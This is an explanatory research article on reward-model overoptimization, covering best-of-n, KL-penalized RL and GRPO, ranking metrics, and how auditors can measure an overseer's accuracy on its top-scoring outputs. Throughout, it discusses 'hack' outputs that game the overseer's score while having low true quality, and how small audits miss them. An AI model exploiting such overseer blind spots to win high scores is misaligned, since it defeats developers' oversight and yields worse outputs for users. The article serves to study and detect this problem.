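# Overseer accuracy on the best-scoring outputs and its importance for training

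## How selection and training use an overseer's scores

Developers improve language models largely by having an overseer score the models' outputs, then either keeping the highest-scoring outputs or training the model to produce more like them. The overseer can be a person, a reward model (a neural network that learns from human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer), another language model acting as a judge, or a suite of software tests. All of these overseers make mistakes. Because high-scoring outputs are the ones kept or reinforced, a mistake that gives a bad output a top score can do damage that an equally large mistake in the middle of the scale would not. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore asked whether an overseer's accuracy on the best-scoring outputs matters more than its average accuracy.

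The proxy score is the overseer's score for an output, and selection or training raises it. The gold score is the quality people actually want. Nobody can measure it directly, so studies approximate it with expert grades, answer keys or a stronger model. The policy is the model that writes the outputs, which the developer samples from or trains.

### An example with three kinds of output

The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which a useful overseer leads to a bad result. For one prompt, the starting policy writes three kinds of output:

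| Kind of output | Frequency | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score here is 60% gold score and 40% an irrelevant feature that the overseer has come to reward. The hack has the maximum amount of that feature, so its proxy score is slightly higher than the good output's.

This overseer gives its highest scores to the worst of the three kinds of output. It still looks accurate on ordinary outputs, where the correlation between its scores and the gold scores is about 0.88 and it puts two outputs of different kinds in the right order 92% of the time.

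Suppose the developer uses best-of-n, which draws n outputs for the prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The kept output is fair only if all n draws are fair, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It is a hack if at least one draw is a hack, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Its expected gold score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance that a hack wins | Expected proxy score | Expected gold score |
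|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Selecting from a few outputs helps considerably, because it removes the fair outputs, which the overseer judges correctly. The gold score peaks at n = 4. After that, almost no fair outputs are left to remove, and further draws mainly give the hack more chances to appear. From n = 19 onwards, the developer would do better to take a single output at random. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only that score would think the outputs were steadily improving. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with real reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

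The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. The result depends heavily on the hack making up 2% of outputs. If it made up one output in ten thousand, best-of-100 would return it about 1% of the time, and the expected gold score would be just under 0.9.

### Best-of-n and the distance it moves

Best-of-n changes the distribution of outputs that users see without changing the model's weights. Researchers measure this change with the KL divergence, which is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats the KL divergence as the amount of optimization done and gives a simple case. If a developer keeps sampling until an output falls in some chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's original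 probability. Producing only the 2% hack would therefore mean a divergence of about 3.9 nats.

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. It gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.62 at n = 100. The divergence grows so slowly that Gao and his co-authors reached only about 10 nats when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers present it as exact. It is close to the true divergence when the policy rarely writes the same output twice in n draws, which is normal for long text, but it can be far off when there are few distinct outputs. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula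 grows without limit as n increases. If each kind in Gans's example is a single output, the true divergence at n = 16 is about 1.0 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Published distances for short answers and multiple-choice tasks may therefore overstate how far selection has moved the output distribution.

Selected outputs are often used as training data. As Beirami and colleagues note, the makers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on best-of-n winners, and others have since worked on distilling the best-of-n distribution into a new model. When the overseer wrongly ranks an output first, the model is then trained to imitate that output.

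### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The standard objective is the average proxy score minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps outputs from drifting too far from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the overseer is trustworthy only near its training data.

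The objective's exact solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(proxy score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. A large β leaves the policy nearly unchanged, while a small β concentrates it on the outputs with the highest proxy scores. For the three outputs, the expected gold score is 0.82 at β = 0.1, 0.86 at β = 0.03, 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. Gans shows that it approaches 0.4, the gold score of the hack, as β approaches zero.

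The rise and fall are the same as with best-of-n, but the turning point has a different cause. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the hack would win just as often with a lead of 0.0001. Under the KL penalty, the size of the lead also matters, so a small error in the top scores does little harm until the penalty is weak. The hack starts out 24.5 times rarer than the good output, and its lead of 0.02 offsets this only once β falls to about 0.006.

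The KL divergence figures for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although the trained policy had moved further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

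### Group-normalized training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used way of doing such training. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score, and they reinforce outputs that beat the prediction. GRPO compares each output with others for the same prompt. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes a group of outputs for a prompt. DeepSeek used 64.
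2. The overseer scores each output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. An update makes outputs with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change.
5. A separate KL term pulls the policy back towards a reference model. DeepSeek set its coefficient to 0.04. Recent statements of the method, such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), allow zero.

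The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". Training therefore depends on how an overseer's scores differ between answers to the same prompt. If the overseer scores all of those answers too generously by the same amount, the error does no harm.

A typical group in the three-output example has 32 good outputs, 31 fair ones and one hack, with advantages of about 1.0, −1.0 and 1.2 respectively. The hack gets the strongest push of any single output, but because there is only one, nearly all the weight in the update goes into moving probability from fair answers to good ones. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the outputs below the mean carry as much total weight as those above it. This is a reason to doubt that only accuracy on the best-scoring outputs matters in this kind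 of training, since an overseer that confused good with fair answers would send most of the update in the wrong direction.

Suppose that later in training the fair outputs have gone, and a group holds 62 good answers and two hacks that each score 0.02 higher than the good answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each hack an advantage above 5 and each good answer about −0.2. A gap of any other size would give the same advantages. In effect, the normalization weakens the KL penalty wherever the scores in a group are close together, as they are once a policy has learned to write mostly high-scoring outputs.

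With pass/fail scoring, if a test suite accepts every output in a group, or none, all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the group then contributes only the KL term to the policy update. If the test suite accepts only one of 64 outputs, that output gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas if it accepts 32, each gets 1. A false positive, a bad output that the overseer accepts, gets the same advantage as a correct answer in the same group, so it has the most influence on hard prompts, where few other outputs pass. *FIPO* (2026) explains that every token in an output gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the faulty step along with the rest of the output.

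### How studies usually check an overseer

Before relying on an overseer, researchers normally compare its judgments with people's. They have experts or labellers grade a sample of outputs, then report a correlation or the share of pairs on which the overseer and the people agree. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a reward model in place of human evaluation, citing the model's 75.2% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

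The outputs in such a sample usually come from the starting policy or from models like it, so outputs that are rare under the policy are rare in the sample too. If an auditor grades 100 random outputs from the three-output example, there is a 13% chance that none of them is a hack, and the auditor would then report a perfect correlation. Best-of-100 returns a hack whenever there is at least one among its 100 outputs, which happens 87% of the time. Selection therefore favors the very outputs that a small audit tends to miss. If the auditor had graded winners of best-of-100 instead, the overseer's scores would have put practically every pair of different kinds of output in the wrong order.

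Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it can make outputs common that the starting policy almost never produced. Gao and colleagues describe how this might happen with answer length. In their example, longer answers are better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. Optimization then makes the policy's answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

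In the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their larger reward model agreed with individual labellers on pairs of summaries from the same policy. It agreed on 70.8% of pairs from a small supervised model and 69.7% from a larger one, but only 62.3% from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Some of that drop is probably because the trained policy's summaries were harder to tell apart. Labellers agreed with one another on 60.4% of those pairs (with a margin of error of about six points), compared with 70.8% for the larger supervised model. Still, a routine check on the supervised models' summaries would have reported about 70% agreement, overstating how often the reward model agreed with labellers on the outputs that training produced.

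One response is to keep updating the overseer. The DeepSeek team warned that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy. In one variant of GRPO, they kept training the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

### What the claim says

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong version of the claim, concluding that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy in high-reward regions and that an overseer able to rank high-quality outputs correctly is sufficient to guide training. A more testable version would be that, for a given starting policy and amount of selection or training, the gold score of the result depends more on the overseer's accuracy on the best-scoring outputs than on its average agreement with experts on ordinary ones.

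"Best-scoring" has to mean best by the overseer's score, the proxy score, because selection acts on that score. Zhang and colleagues define their high-reward region by the gold score, and in the three-output example the two definitions give opposite diagnoses. The overseer's serious mistake is about the hack, which has the lowest gold score but the highest proxy score, so the gold definition places the mistake at the bottom and the proxy definition places it at the top. The reverse mistake, giving an excellent output a low proxy score, is little more than a missed opportunity for the developer if such outputs are rare. If they are common, it can make the result worse than the starting point. For example, if the hack is removed and the overseer scores the good outputs below the fair ones, selection picks fair outputs, with a gold score of 0.6, when a random draw would average 0.75.

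The stronger the selection pressure, the narrower the range of top scores over which the overseer's accuracy matters. When ties are rare, the winner of best-of-n ranks on average n/(n + 1) of the way up the proxy ranking, which is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100. Selecting from four outputs relies on the overseer across a broad upper part of its range, so average agreement may be a fair guide there, but it is a much poorer guide at n = 100.

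An overseer can also misjudge the top outputs in two ways. It can rank a very good output above an excellent one, or it can rank a bad output above all the good ones, which is much more harmful. If the hack in the example had a gold score of 0.85 instead of 0.4, and every proxy score stayed the same, the overseer would still put the wrong output first. But the expected gold score would rise from 0.75 to a peak of 0.89 and then fall slowly towards 0.85, staying above its starting value.

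Zhang and colleagues treat errors at the top as misordering. In their model, gold scores run evenly from 0 to 1, and the overseer reverses the order of the top c per cent but gets everything else right. However hard the policy optimizes against this overseer, it ends up at the lower edge of the reversed region. If the top tenth is reversed, that edge is a gold score of 0.9, while a random output averages 0.5. With an overseer like the one in Gans's example, the policy ends up at the worst output available. Experts can detect misordering by ranking a handful of good answers. Finding a bad output that the overseer scores at the top is harder, because someone has to grade the outputs that selection or training actually picked.

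## Measuring accuracy at the top of a ranking

An audit can reveal an overseer's mistakes at the top of a ranking only if it reports a measure that is sensitive to them, and the most common measures are only weakly sensitive. For example, say ten outputs for one prompt have gold scores from 10 down to 1, and two judges score them, each using every number from 1 to 10 once. Judge T swaps the best and third-best outputs, Judge B swaps the eighth-best and the worst, and both rank the rest correctly.

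### Correlation over the whole ranking

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. With proxy scores s and gold scores g, it is

r = Σ(s − s̄)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(g − ḡ)²].

A single extreme point can dominate a Pearson correlation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to evaluate automatic scoring of translations, gives an example in which adding one outlier produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99. An overseer that recognizes one terrible output can therefore have a high Pearson correlation even if it ranks the rest badly.

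Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of outputs and d is the difference between an output's two ranks. Each judge misplaces two outputs by two ranks, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/990, or 0.952. The Pearson correlation is also 0.952 here because the scores are evenly spaced.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Each judge gets 3 of the 45 pairs wrong, so each has a tau of 0.867 and a pairwise accuracy of 93%.

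All these figures are the same for both judges, because a mistake counts equally wherever it occurs in the ranking. Yet a developer who kept the top-scored output would end up with a gold score of 8 using Judge T and 10 using Judge B.

In a long ranking, Kendall's tau can be a poor measure of agreement at the top. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. Ranking by number of incoming links and by PageRank gave nearly the same top 20, but the tau between them was only 0.75 because they ordered vast numbers of obscure pages differently. Two other measures, closeness and harmonic centrality, had a tau of 0.92 but no page in common in their top 20s.

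### Measures that give more weight to the top

Other measures do separate the two judges, some much more sharply than others.

| Measure | Judge T (top three reversed) | Judge B (bottom three reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Weighted Kendall's tau | 0.722 | 0.949 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.9) | 0.855 | 0.989 |
| NDCG at 3 | 0.949 | 1 |
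| Precision at 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision at 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Partial area under the ROC curve | 0 | 1 |
| Recovery | 0.56 | 1 |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the output with the highest proxy score also has the highest gold score. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports a version in which one preferred response must outscore three others, so a single wrong comparison fails the item. A reward model that gets 90% of those comparisons right could score from 70% (if each error falls on a different item) to 90% (if the errors fall three to an item). All wrong choices lower top-1 accuracy equally, whether the chosen output is nearly the best or the worst available.

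Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scored outputs that are truly among the k best, regardless of their order. This suits a developer who keeps the top k outputs as training data. But a developer who keeps only one output and measures precision at 3 would miss Judge T's mistake.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, is higher when the judge ranks good outputs near the top. Each output in the top k contributes a gain divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position in the judge's ranking. NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for a perfect ranking. The gain may be the gold score itself, as in the table, or 2^(gold score) − 1. Switching from the first to the second lowers Judge T's NDCG at 3 from 0.949 to 0.739, so NDCG figures are comparable only between studies that use the same gain.

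The cut-off at k matters too. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that NDCG over the full list, with the usual logarithmic discount, tends to 1 for every ranking method as the list grows. Even with ten outputs, a judge that ranked them exactly backwards would get 0.67.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark, and again by the quality of the outputs each one picked in best-of-16. The two rankings had an NDCG of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 0.26. Most of the NDCG comes from both rankings having the same reward model in first place. The model that ranked second in best-of-16 ranked last on the benchmark.

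Weighted Kendall's tau gives each pair of outputs a weight and compares the total weight of correctly ordered pairs with that of wrongly ordered pairs. Vigna's version gives the pair at ranks i and j a weight of 1/i + 1/j, so swapping first and second place lowers tau far more than swapping ninth and tenth. On the Wikipedia rankings, it was 0.95 between incoming links and PageRank and 0.28 between closeness and harmonic centrality, which fits what a reader sees when comparing the top 20s.

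Rank-biased overlap compares the sets of outputs at the top of two rankings. If A(d) is the share of outputs that the two top-d lists have in common, the overlap is (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹A(d), summed over all depths d. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) explains that a smaller p puts more of the weight on the first few places. The measure works when the lists are incomplete, for instance when experts have ranked only their favorite 20 outputs. The figures in the table assume complete agreement below tenth place. Some studies stop the sum at the end of the list, which lowers every value. Ma and colleagues do this with six reward models and p = 0.8, so their reported overlap of 0.57 should be compared with the 0.74 that two identical rankings would score, rather than with 1.

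The area under the ROC curve requires a gold standard that labels each output good or bad. For any threshold on the proxy score, the true positive rate is the share of good outputs above it, and the false positive rate is the share of bad outputs above it. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random good output outscores a random bad one. According to *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022), this area can be misleading when one class is much rarer than the other.

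A partial area keeps only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below some limit β. As *Lower-Left Partial AUC* (2024) explains, this compares the good outputs with only the highest-scored bad ones. Suppose only the two best of the ten outputs are good. Judge T then has a full area of 0.875, but its top-scored output is bad, so its partial area up to β = 1/8 is zero. This measure is useful for finding bad outputs that an overseer scores at the top, and the slope of the same part of the curve appears in the theory of best-of-n. However, the partial area depends on where the auditor draws the line between good and bad. If the five best outputs all count as good, both judges have perfect scores.

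### Recovery and regret

Regret is the gold score of the best available output minus that of the chosen one. For Judge T it is 2. Recovery puts the same loss on a relative scale:

recovery = (gold score of the judge's choice − average gold score) / (best gold score − average gold score).

Recovery is 0 on average for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. Judge T's recovery is (8 − 5.5)/(10 − 5.5), or 0.56. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) recommends reporting recovery and top-1 accuracy whenever a judge selects outputs. Landesberg averages the numerator and denominator separately over prompts before dividing, so that prompts with nearly identical outputs don't dominate the result.

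Unlike the ranking measures, regret and recovery depend on how much worse the chosen output is than the best one. If the three best outputs had gold scores of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, Judge T's Spearman correlation and top-1 accuracy would not change, but its recovery would be 0.95.

For the same reason, high pairwise accuracy does not guarantee a good result. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that a small pairwise error on the starting policy's outputs does not imply small regret in true reward.

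### Within-prompt and pooled correlation

Many audits compute a single correlation between proxy and gold scores across all outputs for all prompts. This pooled correlation partly reflects how well the overseer's scores track which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Within-prompt correlation removes that part by subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

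If a share b of the variance in both sets of scores lies between prompts, then

pooled correlation = b × (correlation of prompt averages) + (1 − b) × (within-prompt correlation).

With b = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.8 between prompt averages, the pooled correlation would be 0.64 even if the judge could not rank answers to the same prompt at all. In practice, the pooled correlation can be much higher than the within-prompt correlation. In Landesberg's audit of Chatbot Arena answers, they were 0.47 and 0.27.

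The prompt averages do matter when a developer selects across prompts, for example by keeping the highest-scored 30% of a large dataset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They adjusted each proxy score by subtracting the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This cannot change which answer best-of-n picks, but it lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models in their main analysis.

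One experiment compared reward models trained with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained without it had slightly better within-prompt accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers kept using their scores were rated 0.12 points lower. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer will use the scores. Within-prompt measures suit best-of-n and GRPO, while filtering a dataset requires a measure of the whole kept set.

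### Tied scores

Judges that grade on a coarse scale often give several outputs the same score. Deutsch and colleagues found that judges built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied on 47% to 70% of pairs of translations of the same sentence. Two systems with continuous scores tied on at most 1.3% of pairs.

When several outputs share the top score, one of them is chosen at random. In an example from Landesberg, four outputs have gold scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the chosen output has an expected gold score of 0.74 and recovery is zero, even though the judge put no pair in the wrong order.

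Rank correlations treat ties in different ways. Tau-a divides C − D by the number of all pairs, tied or not. Tau-b divides it by √[(C + D + G)(C + D + S)], where G is the number of pairs tied only in the gold scores and S is the number tied only in the proxy scores. Suppose a third judge ties the three best outputs and ranks the other seven correctly. Its tau-b is 0.97, higher than Judge B's, but it picks the best output only a third of the time if ties are broken at random. Its tau-a is 0.93. Corsi and Urbano explain that tau-a equals the expected tau when ties are broken at random, so it is the more natural choice for an overseer whose ties are broken that way.

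Breaking ties by a fixed rule can inflate the accuracy measured in an audit. Corsi and Urbano found that sorting tied search results by document ID inflated the similarity of two rankings, because the tied documents appeared in the same order in both. The same error could occur in an audit if the data file always listed the preferred answer first and the software picked the first of the tied answers.

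Ties can also remove difficult prompts from the average. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the correlation for that prompt is undefined, and analysts usually drop it. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one system's scores into a few broad bands, its average correlation rose sharply because sentences whose translations now all had the same score were dropped. Recovery avoids this problem by keeping such prompts and treating the judge's choice as random.

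### Why correlation falls inside a narrow slice

Measuring accuracy at the top by the correlation among only the highest-scored outputs nearly always gives a lower figure than the overall correlation, even when the overseer judges those outputs as well as any others. This effect, called range restriction, occurs because these outputs have similar proxy scores, so the differences that the overseer can detect among them are small compared with its usual errors.

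Suppose proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation r, and let u be the standard deviation of the proxy scores inside the slice divided by their overall standard deviation. The correlation inside the slice is then

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For a judge with r = 0.7, u is 0.41 in the top-scored tenth of outputs, and the correlation there is 0.37. The same judge's correlation is 0.29 in the top 1%, 0.37 in the bottom tenth (by symmetry), and only 0.07 in the middle tenth, where the scores are packed most tightly.

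Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) found this effect in real data in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. Maxime Peyrard had earlier concluded that automatic measures of summary quality disagree strongly about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari and colleagues divided the range of scores into thirds and compared the measures within each. For the measures BERTScore and MoverScore, the average tau on one dataset was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.30 in the bottom third, 0.40 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. They concluded that the width of the range mattered more than its position. They compared automatic measures with one another and not with human experts, but the statistical problem is the same.

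If the overall correlation is 0.7, a correlation of 0.37 in the top tenth is therefore no evidence that the overseer's judgement is worse there, but a correlation of 0.1 would be. A more direct check is to plot average gold score against proxy score. In the normal example, average gold score rises by 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation of proxy score, in every slice. If the line flattens or turns down at the top, as it does in Gans's example, the overseer really is less reliable there.

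### Estimating accuracy from a limited number of grades

A random sample of 500 outputs contains only about five from the top 1% by proxy score. If experts find all five acceptable, up to 45% of the top 1% could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

The problem is just as severe when predicting the result of best-of-n. An output that outscores a fraction u of the others wins with probability proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, so an auditor can estimate the winners' average gold score by grading randomly chosen outputs and weighting each grade by uⁿ⁻¹. But when n is large, nearly all the weight falls on a few outputs. If the grades are equally noisy, 500 random grades carry about as much information as grades of 500 × (2n − 1)/n² winners, which is 219 winners at n = 4 and only 10 at n = 100.

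One remedy is to oversample high scorers. Instead of grading 500 outputs drawn at random, the auditor might grade 100 from the top 1% and 400 from the rest. If a fifth of the top 1% are false positives, the standard error of the estimated rate in that group falls from 18 percentage points to 4, while the standard error for the rest rises by only about 11%. To estimate an average over all outputs, the auditor must then give the top group a weight of 1% and the rest 99%. Otherwise, the top group would make up a fifth of the result.

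Another remedy is to run the selection and grade the selected outputs, which gives their gold score directly, without reweighting. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* for a verifier that predicts the probability that an answer is correct. They compared its predictions with actual correctness on the answers that best-of-64 chose. These grades apply only to the overseer, policy and n that produced the selected outputs.

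If all N outputs for a prompt already have grades, an auditor can estimate the result for every n up to N at once by averaging over all possible sets of n outputs. There is no need to list those sets. Without ties, an output that outscores c others wins in a fraction C(c, n − 1)/C(N, n) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each gold score by this fraction and adding up gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gold score for best-of-n. For the ten outputs, the results are:

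| Outputs drawn (n) | Perfect judge | Judge T | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 7.24 | 7.24 |
| 5 | 9.17 | 8.44 | 9.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

With two draws, the judges do equally well. Every pair of outputs is equally likely to come up, so an error at the bottom of the ranking does as much harm as an equally large one at the top. The case for measuring accuracy at the top is therefore weak for best-of-2. With five draws, Judge B's mistakes no longer matter, because a set of five always includes something better than the bottom three. Judge T does best with five draws and gets worse with more.

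Experts also make random errors in their grades, which lower the measured correlation. The measured correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the grades' reliability, the share of their variance that reflects real quality. With a reliability of 0.8, the measured correlation in the audit of the normal example would be 0.63 overall instead of 0.7. Quality varies less in the top tenth, so the same errors reduce the reliability there to about 0.70, and the measured correlation would be 0.31 instead of 0.37.

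Random errors in the expert grades also distort recovery. The output with the highest grade often received it partly by luck, so the best available result looks better than it is and the overseer's recovery looks worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore describe sorting by observed ratings as an upper limit on observed quality, not true quality. Random errors do not inflate the average grade of the selected outputs in this way. But if the experts share the overseer's biases and favor the same confident but wrong answers, more grades from such experts will not reveal the mistake.

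### Certifying a best-of-n curve

Developers often choose n, the number of draws, from a curve of accuracy against n. A separate confidence interval for each point is then too weak, because the developer picks the best-looking point after seeing them all. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, September 2026) calculates how many outputs an auditor needs for a band that contains the whole curve with 95% confidence.

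An audit needs many answers partly because a rare wrong answer can get the top score. Suppose a wrong answer outscores everything else and appears with probability 3ε/K per draw. It would lower accuracy at n = K by up to about 3ε, so an auditor who wants a precision of ±ε must generate on the order of K/ε answers to rule it out. For n up to 64 and a precision of about three percentage points, that is roughly 2,000 answers. Every valid audit needs a sample of this order, even if the accuracy curve turns out to be smooth.

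An auditor can grade far fewer outputs than it generates. As the auditor draws outputs one by one, the winner changes only when a new output beats every earlier score. Without ties, the chance that the nth output sets such a record is 1/n, so on average there are fewer than five records in 64 outputs and just over five in 100. Grading only the records gives the winner's grade for every n, which makes this method attractive when people do the grading.

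The rest of the audit's workload depends on how it handles differences between questions. At n = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct came from some questions being harder than others. Sarkar and Baichoo remove this part by including every question in each round. They draw two fresh sequences of answers per question and use disagreements between the two selected answers to measure the remaining noise. The audit stops extending the sequences once the band is narrow enough at the larger values of n.

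On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, this took 79,133 answers for n up to 64, compared with 192,000 for a standard fixed design. It also needed 6,160 grades, but only 256 separate checks, because an automatic grader could reuse its result whenever an answer was repeated. Experts grading essays could not reuse grades this way. Sarkar and Baichoo also optimized the oversampling of high-scoring answers for cases where the auditor already knows the distribution of proxy scores. On two sets of programming answers, their design needed 3% to 12% fewer grades than two existing designs, but it still needed more than 5,000.

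The overseer in the MMLU-Pro study was the model's average log-probability for the words in its answer. Best-of-64 raised accuracy from 73.6% to 76.7%, while a perfect selector would have reached 96.0%, so the overseer recovered about 14% of the possible gain. Sarkar and Baichoo also examined 217 stored sets of answers and scores from other studies. Accuracy at n = 64 was never more than about three points below its best value at any smaller n. This is evidence against severe overoptimization at moderate n on questions with checkable answers. However, the main 185 sets contained only 100 answers per question, so they would usually not have included a false positive that occurs once in several thousand draws.

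## Theory of best-of-n selection

How well an overseer's average agreement predicts the result of best-of-n depends on its errors on the outputs it scores highest. In the simplest model, these errors are like its errors on all other outputs, so the overall correlation determines the result.

### When the overall correlation is enough

Suppose that the proxy and gold scores for one prompt are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. Then

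gold score = r × proxy score + noise,

where the noise averages zero whatever the proxy score is. Best-of-n uses only the proxy scores, so the winner's noise also averages zero. The winner's expected gold score is therefore r × m, where m is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Gain with a perfect overseer (m) | Gain with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
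| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 |

Recovery equals the correlation r at every n. An overseer with a correlation of 0.7 that chooses from 100 outputs does about as well as a perfect one that chooses from 16. As n grows, the winner's proxy score overstates its gold score by more, but this isn't overoptimization, because the gold score keeps rising. An auditor who knew r would learn nothing useful from separately measuring accuracy on the top-scoring outputs.

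The gains grow slowly even with a perfect overseer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) mainly study how the amount of preference data limits the gain, but they also prove a limit that holds for any overseer. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a method that moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average gold score by at most σ√(2K). They prove this by showing that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then choosing the t that minimizes this bound. For best-of-100, the limit is 2.69 standard deviations. Perfect selection gains 2.51, which is already close to the most that any method could achieve with the same divergence.

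The result r × m requires only that proxy scores are normal (which gives the values of m), that draws are independent, and that the average gold score rises linearly with the proxy score. Linearity is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the average gold score rises linearly up to a proxy score of 1.5 and is flat above it, so the overseer cannot tell good outputs from excellent ones. With r = 0.7 for the original line, the overall correlation falls only to 0.67, and the gain at n = 4 falls only from 0.72 to 0.66. But at n = 100 the gain falls from 1.76 to about 1.07, because nearly every winner has a proxy score above 1.5.

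### A rare error with the highest score

The damage is greater if the line turns down. Suppose one output in a thousand is a hack that outscores every ordinary output. As in the three-output example, best-of-n selects a hack whenever it draws at least one, so the chance of selecting a hack is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. While n is small, this is roughly n/1,000, so doubling n roughly doubles the risk.

To see the effect on quality, suppose the ordinary outputs follow the normal model with r = 0.7, and each hack has a proxy score of 5 and a gold score of −2.

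| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance that a hack wins | Expected gold score without hacks | Expected gold score with hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.27 | −0.43 |

The gold score peaks at about 1.42 near n = 70. At n = 1,000, it is lower than the developer would get by picking an output at random.

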